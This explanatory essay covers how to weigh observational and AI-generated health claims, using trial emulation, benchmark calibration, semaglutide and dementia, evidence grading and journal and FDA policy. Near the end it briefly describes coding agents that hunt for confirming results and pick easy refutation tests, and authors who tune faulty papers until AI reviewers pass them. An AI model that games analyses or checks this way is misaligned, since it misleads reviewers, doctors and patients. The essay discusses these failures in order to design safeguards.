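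The BMJ review also leaves out most of the studies that readers depend on. The reviewers excluded 541 papers after reading them, and 446 of those emulated hypothetical trials, which had no randomized result to compare against. In the studies they kept, the researchers already had access to the trial's result, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. A team whose emulation disagreed with a famous trial may have changed the analysis or never published it.

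Less careful observational studies agreed less well with trials. The BMJ review cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trials. Those observational studies overstated the effect on mortality by 31% on average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews and found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial results. But the two kinds of study differed by an extreme amount in 43% of the comparisons and pointed in significantly opposite directions in 18%.

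In RCT-DUPLICATE, the differences between emulation and trial mostly ran from −0.38 to 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, which gives a rough idea of how far off a single good emulation can be. If the ARB estimate of 0.80 is as reliable as those emulations, a trial could plausibly give anything from 0.55 to 1.18. Part of that range comes from the trials' own chance error, but the range is much wider than the confidence interval an analyst would report with the estimate.

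### Emulation or approximation

Vart proposed in October 2026 that researchers call their analysis an "approximation" of a trial instead of an "emulation". Readers will give too much credit to an analysis that falls short of "emulation", but only slightly too little to one that comes closer to a trial than "approximation" suggests. Vart's argument is based partly on what medical records leave out. At one New York hospital, 36% of smoking entries were "unknown", and 55% of patients had impossible changes in their records, such as from current smoker to never smoker. Patients and doctors in observational data also know which treatment was given. In one study, people who started statins were 46% more likely to receive a dementia diagnosis, possibly because they watched for side effects and reported memory problems sooner.

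Vart goes too far in comparing a poor emulation to a coin flip. Wang and Schneeweiss calculated how much their less close pairs agreed beyond chance. The score was 0.31, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the agreement was weak but better than a coin flip would give. "Approximation" is still the more accurate word for most of these studies, though a reader would learn more from the size of the expected error than from either name.

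Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2022) argue in *Are Target Trial Emulations (TTEs) the “gold standard” for observational studies?* that even a carefully designed observational study can't remove some confounding. An emulation can fairly compare two COVID-19 vaccines, because people's characteristics had almost no effect on which one they received. It can't fairly compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, who differ in wealth, habits and willingness to see a doctor. They also cite an emulation that correctly found that statins reduce deaths but found that blood pressure drugs increase them, contrary to many trials.

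That last result gives reason to doubt the ARB claim, at least in its original form, which compared users with non-users. Pearce and Vandenbroucke suggest checking how much adjustment changes the estimate. If adjustment lowers a relative risk of 2.0 only to 1.9, imperfectly measured confounders are unlikely to explain the remaining association. If it lowers the relative risk to 1.4, better measurements would probably have lowered it further.

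### Reproducing a known trial first

A team can measure a method's error by applying it to a question that a trial has already answered. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* describes a study that compared two types of blood pressure drug in people with advanced kidney disease. The investigators first reproduced the results of trials in people with moderate kidney disease, then used the same analysis for people with advanced disease.

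Wang, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark, Expand, and Calibration (BenchExCal) Trial Emulation Approach*, go further and use the error to correct the new estimate. The method has three steps:

1. Benchmark. Emulate a completed trial of the same drug, and subtract the logarithm of the trial's result from the logarithm of the emulation's. The difference is the gap.
2. Expand. Use the same data and design on the new question.
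3. Calibrate. Subtract the gap from the new estimate, and widen the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the gap.

Because the new study may be more or less precise than the benchmark, the method scales the gap:

corrected log ratio = new log ratio − gap × (standard error of new emulation / standard error of benchmark emulation)

One formula in the paper has a plus sign here, but the paper's own definition of the gap requires a minus.

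RCT-DUPLICATE includes two trials of an ARB, so the method can be applied to the dementia claim. ONTARGET compared the ARB with another type of blood pressure drug and found a hazard ratio of 1.01 for heart disease and stroke. The emulation gave 0.83, so the observational data made the ARB look about 18% better than it did in the trial. If the dementia estimate is 0.80 with an interval of 0.74 to 0.87, dividing 0.80 by 0.822 (0.83 / 1.01) gives 0.97. The corrected interval is 0.85 to 1.11, which no longer shows a benefit.

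TRANSCEND compared the same ARB with a placebo. The trial's estimate was 0.92 and the emulation's was 0.88, a much smaller gap. With TRANSCEND as the benchmark, the corrected estimate is 0.83, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.98, which still shows a benefit. Both benchmarks are defensible, although neither trial measured dementia. The registered plan therefore has to name the benchmark before anyone knows which one helps the claim.

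The correction assumes that the error on the old question carries over to the new one, an assumption described as untestable in slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy. The assumption is more plausible when the questions are similar, such as preventing clots after a hip replacement and after a knee replacement. The method's early results also depended on analytic choices. Using a trial of injected semaglutide as the benchmark for a trial of the oral version, the team found a small gap in one direction when it adjusted by weighting and in the other when it adjusted by matching.

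Teams have rarely used benchmarks because each one takes about as much work as the study itself. An AI analyst removes most of that work, and Habibdoust and Song propose that agents also search for suitable trials. A reviewer can reasonably ask for at least one benchmark with every AI-generated claim about a drug. If the pipeline can't reproduce a known trial result from the same records, nobody should rely on its new finding.

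### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide is a GLP-1 drug, one of a class of diabetes and obesity drugs that imitate a gut hormone. By 2025, a good deal of evidence suggested that these drugs protect against dementia. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (Cummings, Atri and colleagues, 2026) lists the main studies, all in people with type 2 diabetes.

| Study | People | Relative risk of dementia |
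|---|---|---|
| Case–control study of GLP-1 drugs | 176,250 | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.67) |
| Meta-analysis, users versus non-users | 819,511 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) |
| Emulation, semaglutide versus other GLP-1 drugs (Alzheimer's only) | 1,710,995 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.89) |
| Three randomized heart trials, pooled afterward | 15,280 | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) |

Another emulation, using American health records, found a 40% to 70% lower risk of a first Alzheimer's diagnosis, according to *Semaglutide in cognitive dysfunction*. Studies in mice suggested possible mechanisms, including less inflammation in the brain. Randomized data also suggested a lower risk, though the wide interval suggests few cases, and those heart trials weren't designed to answer this question.

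In *Falsification periods seen with an immediate reduction in Alzheimer's disease with semaglutide* (May 2025), Widera found a flaw in the study of American records before results were available from any large trial of semaglutide in Alzheimer's patients. The curves for the two groups separated within 30 days of the first prescription. Alzheimer's disease takes years to develop, so a drug could hardly prevent it in a month. Widera thought it more likely that doctors had prescribed semaglutide to people who were already less likely to receive the diagnosis.

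RCT-DUPLICATE's work on SOUL, a trial of oral semaglutide against placebo for heart disease and strokes, shows how much semaglutide users can differ from a comparison group. Before adjustment, the users had 0.54 times the comparison group's event rate. Adjustment moved the ratio to 0.85, and the trial found 0.86. By Pearce and Vandenbroucke's rule, such a large shift should make a reader expect more hidden confounding. Adjustment was enough here, but doctors routinely record the risk factors for heart disease and are much less likely to record early memory loss.

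The evoke and evoke+ trials gave 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease either oral semaglutide or a placebo. In November 2025 the drug's maker announced that semaglutide had not slowed the disease (NeurologyLive, 2025). The main outcome was the two-year change on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse. Scores worsened by 2.3 points on semaglutide and 2.3 on placebo in evoke, and by 2.2 and 2.1 in evoke+. The differences, semaglutide minus placebo, were −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) and 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38). The investigators had designed the trials to detect a benefit of 0.44 points, which both intervals exclude.

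The trials and the observational studies did not ask the same question.

| | Observational studies | Evoke trials |
|---|---|---|
| People | Type 2 diabetes, no dementia | Early Alzheimer's, confirmed by a scan or spinal fluid test; 14% had diabetes |
| Comparison | Other drugs, or no GLP-1 drug | Placebo |
| Outcome | First recorded diagnosis | Speed of decline |
| What a benefit would mean | The drug prevents or delays dementia | The drug slows a disease already present |

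Cummings and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain the disagreement, and they are right that a drug could prevent a disease without treating it. But anyone diagnosed within months of starting semaglutide already had the disease when they started. For the early benefit in the American records to be real, the drug would have had to delay diagnosis in people like the evoke participants, most of whom had mild impairment. In the trials, the hazard ratios for progression to dementia were 0.98 (0.85 to 1.14) and 0.96 (0.83 to 1.12). The early benefit was therefore probably due to confounding, which probably inflated the later benefit too.

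Semaglutide also lowered several markers of Alzheimer's disease in the spinal fluid by up to 10% without helping patients, much as hormones improved women's cholesterol without protecting their hearts. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* notes that no AI system proposed semaglutide for this use. The trials still matter for AI systems that search for new uses of old drugs, because those systems combine the same two kinds of evidence: associations in records and a plausible mechanism.

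Whether semaglutide prevents Alzheimer's is still unknown. If 5% of older people with diabetes develop dementia in five years and the drug cuts that by a fifth, a trial would need about 14,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Targeting dementia prevention with semaglutide* (Daly and Imbimbo, 2025) argues for enrolling people who carry two copies of APOE4, the gene variant most strongly tied to Alzheimer's. A larger share of them would develop it, so the trial could be smaller.

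### Smoking and lung cancer

By the mid-1960s, the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was strong enough for governments to act on, mainly because the effect was so large. No trial had assigned people to smoke for thirty years. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in English hospitals to 649 other patients. Two of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14.

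The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and a hidden trait explains all of the difference, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of any such trait. The E-value, a later version of this argument, is the smallest risk ratio a confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to fully explain an association. It is 17.5 for a ninefold risk, compared with 2.40 for the vitamin E result in the nurses' study. If ten independent confounders together explained the ninefold risk, each would still need risk ratios of about 1.8, whereas 1.29 was enough for the vitamin C association.

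Risk also rose steadily with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill followed British doctors from 1951 and reported in 1956 that annual lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men were 0.07 in non-smokers, 0.47 in light smokers, 0.86 in moderate smokers and 1.66 in heavy smokers. A dose response is weak evidence by itself, because deaths in Norfolk also fell steadily as vitamin C rose. It carries more weight when the top group has over twenty times the risk of the bottom group, because a confounder would have to rise just as steeply with every extra cigarette to explain the pattern.

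The evidence on smoking also came from studies with different weaknesses. Hospital comparisons relied on patients' memories after diagnosis, while the study of doctors recorded smoking before anyone fell ill. Doctors who quit had lower risks than those who continued. National lung cancer rates rose decades after cigarettes became popular, in men before women, and tobacco tar caused tumors on the skin of mice. Pearce and Vandenbroucke recommend this approach of comparing studies whose likely biases point in different directions. The hormone studies had also agreed with one another, but most shared the same flaw.

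An AI analyst is unlikely to find a new, very strong association in a survey that thousands of teams have already searched. Most of the associations it finds will have ratios between 0.7 and 1.4, the range where observational studies have been least reliable.

### A rule for deciding

A reviewer can start with the size of the effect. The differences in RCT-DUPLICATE suggest that an emulated trial could produce a ratio between about 0.68 and 1.47 even if the treatment does nothing. A claim in that range should, by default, be tested in a randomized trial. Outside that range, a reviewer can consider acting without a randomized trial if studies with different weaknesses agree. The range should be wider for a claim mined from data, because the search favors results with large errors.

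The harm from acting on a false claim depends on how many people would act on it and what they would give up. If Doll and Hill had been wrong, smokers told to quit would have lost little. Giving a pill to healthy people can do more harm, because even the seven extra heart disease cases per 10,000 women a year in the WHI trial would mean 700 a year for every million users. Rejecting a true claim also does harm, so a reviewer should be more willing to act without a trial when patients are dying and have no other treatment.

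Claims about surgery need stronger evidence than claims about drugs, because a patient can stop taking a drug but can't undo an operation. Treatment policies are also hard to reverse. Once doctors believe in a treatment, few will randomly assign patients to go without it, which makes it hard to run a trial that could show the policy is wrong. The best time for a trial is therefore before the treatment is recommended.

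Finally, the reviewer has to consider whether a trial is possible and what it would cost. Nobody can ethically assign people to take a known poison, and a forty-year trial of diet would lose most of its participants. In such cases, the reviewer has to rely on genetic studies, natural experiments and other designs with different biases.

| | Smoking causes lung cancer | Semaglutide prevents Alzheimer's | ARBs prevent more dementia than calcium channel blockers |
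|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Nine times the risk or more | Large, but partly present within a month | 0.80, or 0.83 to 0.97 after benchmarking |
| Harm if wrong | Small, since people only give up smoking | Cost and side effects in healthy people for years | Small, since both drugs treat blood pressure |
| Reversible | Yes | Yes, by stopping | Yes, by switching |
| Trial | Unethical | About 14,000 people for five years | Large but simple |
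| Decision | Act without a trial | Trial before any use for prevention | Trial during ordinary care |

The ARB trial would have to be large because the true effect may be weaker than a relative risk of 0.80. Detecting a relative risk of 0.90 takes about 2,800 dementia cases, which means following roughly 60,000 people for five years if 5% develop the disease. An ordinary trial of that size would be very expensive. But doctors already prescribe both drugs, so clinics could randomly assign one or the other to patients who agree, then count diagnoses in the same insurance records that the AI analyst searched.

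## How much weight to give a claim, and who decides

Few claims will be tested in a trial of 60,000 people, and such a trial takes years. In the meantime, an editor has to decide whether to publish a claim, a funder whether to pay for more work on it, and a doctor whether to mention it to patients. Each decision needs a different amount of evidence, so it helps to grade a claim instead of calling it true or false.

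| Grade | What the claim must have passed | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | The authors supply the log, and the result survives correction for every test in it | Further analysis | Vitamin C and fewer deaths in Norfolk |
| Supported association | The analysis matches a written target trial, most defensible specifications agree, the negative controls show no effect, and a registered test on unseen data gives the same answer | A trial | ARBs and dementia (invented) |
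| Probable cause | The method also reproduces a known trial, and studies with different weaknesses agree. One sound but small trial can also be enough. | Cautious advice, if the treatment is safe and easy to stop | Coffee and relapse of atrial fibrillation, from DECAF's 200 patients |
| Established effect | Large trials agree on an outcome that matters to patients. Where no trial is possible, the effect is too large for any plausible confounder and studies with different weaknesses agree. | A change of practice | Smoking and lung cancer |

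The first check a claim fails sets its grade, however well it does on the others. By 2000, the claim that hormones protect the heart had a plausible biological mechanism, a tiny p-value and the support of most cohort studies. But the analysis behind it did not match any trial that anyone could run, so the claim would have remained a lead. A grade applies only to the exact claim that was checked. The DECAF trial makes it probable that people with atrial fibrillation do better if they keep drinking coffee, but the broader claim that coffee protects the heart is still a lead.

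### How GRADE and ROBINS-I rate the same evidence

Panels that write medical guidelines use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of all the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Trials start at high and observational studies traditionally start at low. A panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, disagree with each other, are imprecise, or cover the wrong people or outcomes, or if similar studies probably went unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is large, if risk rises with the dose, or if the likely confounders would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

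A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 usually counts as large and raises the rating one level. One above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. Smoking's ninefold risk therefore moves its rating from low to high, while the nurses' relative risks of 0.56 for estrogen and 0.66 for vitamin E are too close to 1 to raise a rating. Panels are supposed to raise a rating only when the studies have no serious flaw. Otherwise the useless drug in the immortal-time example would also go up a level, because its relative risk was 0.38.

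ROBINS-I is a tool for rating the bias in a single observational study of a treatment. The assessor describes the target trial, then judges seven possible sources of bias: confounding, the selection of participants, the classification of treatments, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. The overall rating can't be better than the worst of the seven. Panels that use ROBINS-I can start observational evidence at high certainty, but confounding normally brings it down to low, which is where panels that don't use the tool usually start.

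A lead corresponds roughly to very low certainty in GRADE, a supported association to low, a probable cause to moderate and an established effect to high. GRADE and ROBINS-I both start after somebody has chosen a question, which leaves a gap when an AI agent chooses it. ROBINS-I covers picking one result from several analyses of the same question, but neither tool has a place to record that the agent tested thousands of other pairs of variables before it settled on this one. A reviewer therefore has to count the tests before using either tool.

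### One claim worked through as odds

A rough calculation can show how much passing each check should raise confidence in a claim. The numbers here are illustrative and start from the machine search described earlier, with 10,000 hypotheses of which 1 in 100 is true. The odds that any one of them is true are 1 to 99, the ratio of true hypotheses to false ones. Each check a claim passes multiplies its odds by the chance that a true claim passes, divided by the chance that a false claim does.

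| Check | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Odds multiply by | True claims left | False claims left | Probability that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | | | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Significant result | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Second database with the same bias | 80% | 40% | 2 | 64 | 198 | 24% |
| Redesign and negative controls | 80% | 20% | 4 | 51 | 40 | 56% |
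| Positive trial | 80% | 2.5% | 32 | 41 | 1 | 98% |

The trial multiplies the odds by 32 instead of 16 because it tests a benefit named in advance. Half of the 5% false positive rate comes from results that point toward harm, and those no longer count.

A failed check lowers the odds in the same way. If a claim with a 24% chance of being true fails the redesign and negative controls, its chance drops to about 7%. If a claim at 56% fails its trial, it drops only to 21%, because a trial with 80% power misses one real effect in five.

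The answer depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior | After a significant result | After the second database | After redesign and controls | After a positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3% | 11% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 24% | 56% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 78% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 97% | 99% | almost 100% |

Nobody knows the prior for a given claim, and two reasonable reviewers could differ by a factor of ten. They can still work backwards from their confidence in a claim to the prior it implies. The three checks before the trial together multiply the odds by 128, so anyone who is 90% sure of a claim at that point must have given it odds of at least 9 to 128, or about 1 chance in 15, before seeing any data. A prior that high is hard to defend for a randomly chosen pair of variables in a health survey.

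The second database adds so little evidence because it often has the same confounding as the first. Suppose 1 false hypothesis in 20 is confounded badly enough to test positive 80% of the time in any database. Of the 9,900 false hypotheses, about 396 then pass the first test because of confounding and 470 pass by chance. In the second database, 317 of the confounded ones pass again, but only about 24 of the others do. So 39% of the false claims that passed the first test also pass the second, compared with 80% of the true ones, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only about 2. A third database would multiply the odds by only 1.07, because nearly all the remaining false claims are confounded. If all the false positives had been due to chance, the second database would have multiplied the odds by 16, giving the claim a 72% probability of being true.

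This is how one cohort after another could support the hormone claim without making it much more likely. It also means the first multiplier, 16, is too high. Once the confounded hypotheses are included, a significant result multiplies the odds by about 9, and the claim's probability before the trial is 43% instead of 56%.

### What journals require

Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, has one of the strictest rules. According to 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Taiwanese summary of a MedPage Today story, papers that only analyze public data or only use Mendelian randomization must include new experimental validation or additional data from the authors' own institution. In one year the publisher rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES.

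The rule probably stops a lot of poor papers, but the extra data it requires are often weak evidence. A few hundred patients from the authors' own hospital are likely to share the confounding in the survey, so they add about as much as the second database above. They are also too few to detect most of these effects. An experiment in cells or mice avoids the confounding but doesn't show whether the effect holds in people, and neither did semaglutide's promising results in mice. A researcher without access to a hospital can't comply, however good the analysis.

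Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, would rather act earlier, when researchers request the data. Their model is UK Biobank, where a committee reviews each application, the approved research questions are public, and authors must print their application number in every paper. The public question works as a simple preregistration if someone enforces it. In a pilot audit of 321 papers on topics popular in formulaic research, 7% had no valid application number and 25% strayed substantially from the approved question. The share that strayed rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025.

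Those percentages cover only suspicious topics in UK Biobank research. Some of the drift may be legitimate, since UK Biobank can approve changes without publishing them. Maupin and colleagues want it to publish the changes it approves, and suggest that data holders cancel the registration of projects that drift too far.

It is unclear whether controlled access reduces formulaic papers. Spick and colleagues found that the number of papers using UK Biobank grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025, almost as fast as the 2.4-fold growth for NHANES, which anyone can download. That comparison isn't quite fair to UK Biobank, because many of the papers used its genetic summary data, which are open, and because it released new data during those years. Of the nine datasets they flagged, five require an application, credentials or a license for the individual records.

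No one has measured whether the journals' restrictions work either. Frontiers has rejected 12,000 submissions, but other journals may have published them. The 23,005 papers that Spick and colleagues counted had all passed some journal's existing checks. A publisher could find out by choosing at random which submissions get a full audit of the log, then testing the accepted claims from both groups on data that no author had seen.

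The weight given to a claim matters because weak papers are also cited outside journals. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a scheme that sold authorship. Clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

### What the FDA has proposed

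In its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the U.S. FDA recommends steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question and the AI model's role in answering it, then assesses the risk of relying on the model. Next, it plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

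The risk depends on how much the answer relies on the AI and how bad a wrong answer would be. In one of the draft's examples, an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the answer relies less on the AI, so the risk is medium.

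If a company wanted to advertise that its ARB prevents dementia and its only evidence was an AI analysis of insurance records, the risk would be high, and the FDA might request full details of the model, its data and its testing. If the company also had a trial, the AI analysis would matter less. It would be sensible for journals, too, to give the most scrutiny to the claims that depend most on AI.

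The draft fits mined claims less well in other ways. It excludes drug discovery, which arguably includes searching records for new uses of old drugs, so the agency might never learn how many hypotheses the AI tried. Much of the draft also concerns how a company trains and tests a model. That suits a model whose predictions can be checked against what later happened to the patients, but causal claims can't be checked this way.

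The recommendations aren't binding, and the document is labeled "Not for Implementation". The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The need for one is growing. FDA officials quoted in RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference in Philadelphia, say they are seeing more submissions that combine AI with evidence from routine health records.

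It is also uncertain who will finish the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact at the FDA's drug center, said it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are" for AI across the agency. By November the FDA (2026) was calling AI "super intelligence", under an executive order, and describing a regulatory framework for it as a key priority.

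Even a final version would apply to evidence that companies submit, not to the FDA's own judgment. The agency changed the hormone labels partly because of subgroup results that rank below an established effect in the table of grades.

### The falsification-first standard

Fa and Culjak propose a standard for authors and reviewers. An agent's finding would count as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion, until an experiment confirms it. Publishers would require a package that lets anyone run the analysis, and would encourage reviewers to have an agent try to disprove the main claim. Researchers could reasonably skip such attempts when each one took days of work, but with agents they no longer take that long.

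Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an agent system that Huang and colleagues built in 2025, as a working example. It derives predictions from a hypothesis, tests them one after another on existing databases, and combines the results while limiting false positives. In the developers' comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time.

POPPER combines the tests through e-values, which are unrelated to the E-value for confounding. An e-value is a score that averages no more than 1 if there is no effect, so scores from successive tests can be multiplied, much like the odds above. One standard formula for converting a p-value p to an e-value is 1/(2√p). Three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.20 would give e-values of 5, 5 and 1.1, whose product is 28. At a 5% error rate, the product has to reach 20, so this hypothesis passes.

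The scores protect against chance findings, but a confounded claim can still score high. The claim that vitamin C prolongs life would have passed tests on strokes and lung cancer in Norfolk, because smoking and poverty predict the same results. A useful attempt to refute a claim is a test that the claim would fail if it were confounded, such as a negative control or a genetic study.

Authors also shouldn't choose the tests alone, because the coding agents that searched for confirming results when asked would presumably also choose easy refutation tests when asked. The reviewer's agent should pick at least some of the tests, and the authors should not know in advance which ones. So far, the evidence for the standard as a whole comes from POPPER's results and Fa and Culjak's own experiment with two opposed agents, neither of which involved a journal.

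### Whether AI claims need a stricter standard than human ones

Fa and Culjak's standard applies specifically to claims made with the help of agents. The alternative is to hold all claims to the same standard but require fuller disclosure when an agent did the work.

The odds calculation doesn't depend on who ran the tests. A graduate student who uses a script to try 10,000 pairs of variables gets the same 14% as an agent would, and an agent that tests one well-motivated hypothesis starts from a better prior than that student. Geneticists took the same approach with their strict threshold, which is based on the number of variants in the genome and applies to every team. Spick and colleagues compared the nine flagged datasets with genomics. From 2022 to 2025, the number of genomics papers grew 1.4-fold, against 3.0-fold for the flagged datasets, and the genomics titles didn't become noticeably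 more alike. The fields differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that strict common rules work.

A special standard for AI would also depend on authors admitting that they used it. If admitting it means meeting a higher standard, many will hide it, and software can't reliably detect it. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, says that experts can no longer tell real papers from fake ones. The NEJM Group is testing ways to identify AI-generated text, but identifying it wouldn't show whether a paper's claim is true.

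The best argument for treating AI claims differently is that agents make the same mistakes. If hundreds of teams use a model that drops patients who fall exactly on a cutoff, as the agent in the eye study did, the same error will appear in hundreds of papers and look like agreement. That is a good reason to give less weight to agreement among AI analyses, but not to demand a smaller p-value from each one.

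One set of grades for everybody therefore seems right, with one added rule for authors who use an agent. They must hand over the full log, or the reviewer assumes the search covered every pair of variables in the dataset. Honest authors would then gain from disclosure, because their log can only lower the number of tests they have to correct for.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

People can't re-run tens of thousands of analyses a year, so AI will do some of the reviewing. Springer Nature already combines AI-assisted screening with expert review. The FDA's language model, Elsa, helps staff summarize and evaluate documents, and in December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents to support its reviews of new products.

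An AI reviewer may not notice errors that a similar model made. Suppose 20 of 100 papers have a serious error and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognize. If it can recognize all of them, 4 flawed papers get through, and a second reviewer of the same kind would reduce that to about 1. If it can't recognize half of them because it would have made the same errors itself, 12 get through. A second such reviewer would reduce that only to a little over 10, and adding more could never bring it below 10.

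No one has measured how large that shared half really is for health claims. The earlier evidence suggests it isn't small. Two companies' models returned the same wrong estimate, and coding agents from different companies shared more choices with each other than with human teams.

Relying on an AI reviewer is least risky for checks that don't require its own judgment. It can re-run the code and compare the numbers, count the rows and the tests, check the program's fingerprint against the registered one, and run the pipeline on shuffled data. In each case the right answer comes from outside the model. The AI is much less trustworthy on whether a negative control shares the confounder, or which of a hospital's two tables the doctors use. A person should answer those questions, and will have more time to do so if the AI handles the other checks.

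Journals should also expect authors to test their papers on AI reviewers before submitting them. The AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78% of faulty projects when it had the logs and code. If an author generates ten faulty papers and tries them on a copy of that reviewer, the chance that at least one will pass is about 92% (1 − 0.78¹⁰), assuming the outcomes are independent. A journal can make this harder by keeping its reviewing instructions private and using models from several companies. It can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing in papers with planted errors, preferably ones made by a different model from the reviewer.

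### The cost of rejecting true findings

Each of these checks also discards real effects. In the odds example, 100 of the 10,000 hypotheses were true, but only 41 of those became established. The first test discarded 20, the second database 16, the redesign and negative controls 13, and the trial 10.

Whether a check is worth the real effects it misses depends mostly on how many people and how much time and money the next step requires. The redesign and negative controls reduce the number of claims that go to trial from 262 to 91, and the number of real effects those trials confirm from 51 to 41. That is about 17 trials avoided for each real effect missed. This is a good tradeoff when a trial takes 60,000 people and five years. It may be a poor one when clinics can randomize patients between two drugs they already prescribe, or when the disease is deadly and has no treatment.

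Frontiers' rejections may also have kept real findings out of print. If 14% of the 12,000 manuscripts reported real associations, the publisher turned away about 1,700 real findings. If the hypotheses had started with a prior of 1 in 10, the number would be about 7,700. The loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because anyone can recompute a simple association from a public dataset. Spick and colleagues suggest that the scientific community could treat such results as already available online, and so not worth publishing. This works for NHANES but not for a dataset that few people can open, where an unpublished finding may be lost.

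Claims of harm need separate treatment. A possible side effect can justify cautious advice while it is still a supported association if patients have an equally good drug to switch to, because they lose little by switching. But a false alarm can drive people away from a drug that has no substitute. The number of papers based on the FDA's database of reported side effects grew 5.6-fold from 2022 to 2025. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it, as Spick and colleagues point out.

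Editors can lose fewer true claims by separating claims that failed a check from claims that never had a fair test. For example, the team behind the emulation that missed a real difference between diabetes drugs had already rated that emulation as poor. If editors name the check in the rejection letter and say whether the data could have passed it if the claim were true, the next researcher can decide whether to drop the idea or find better records.
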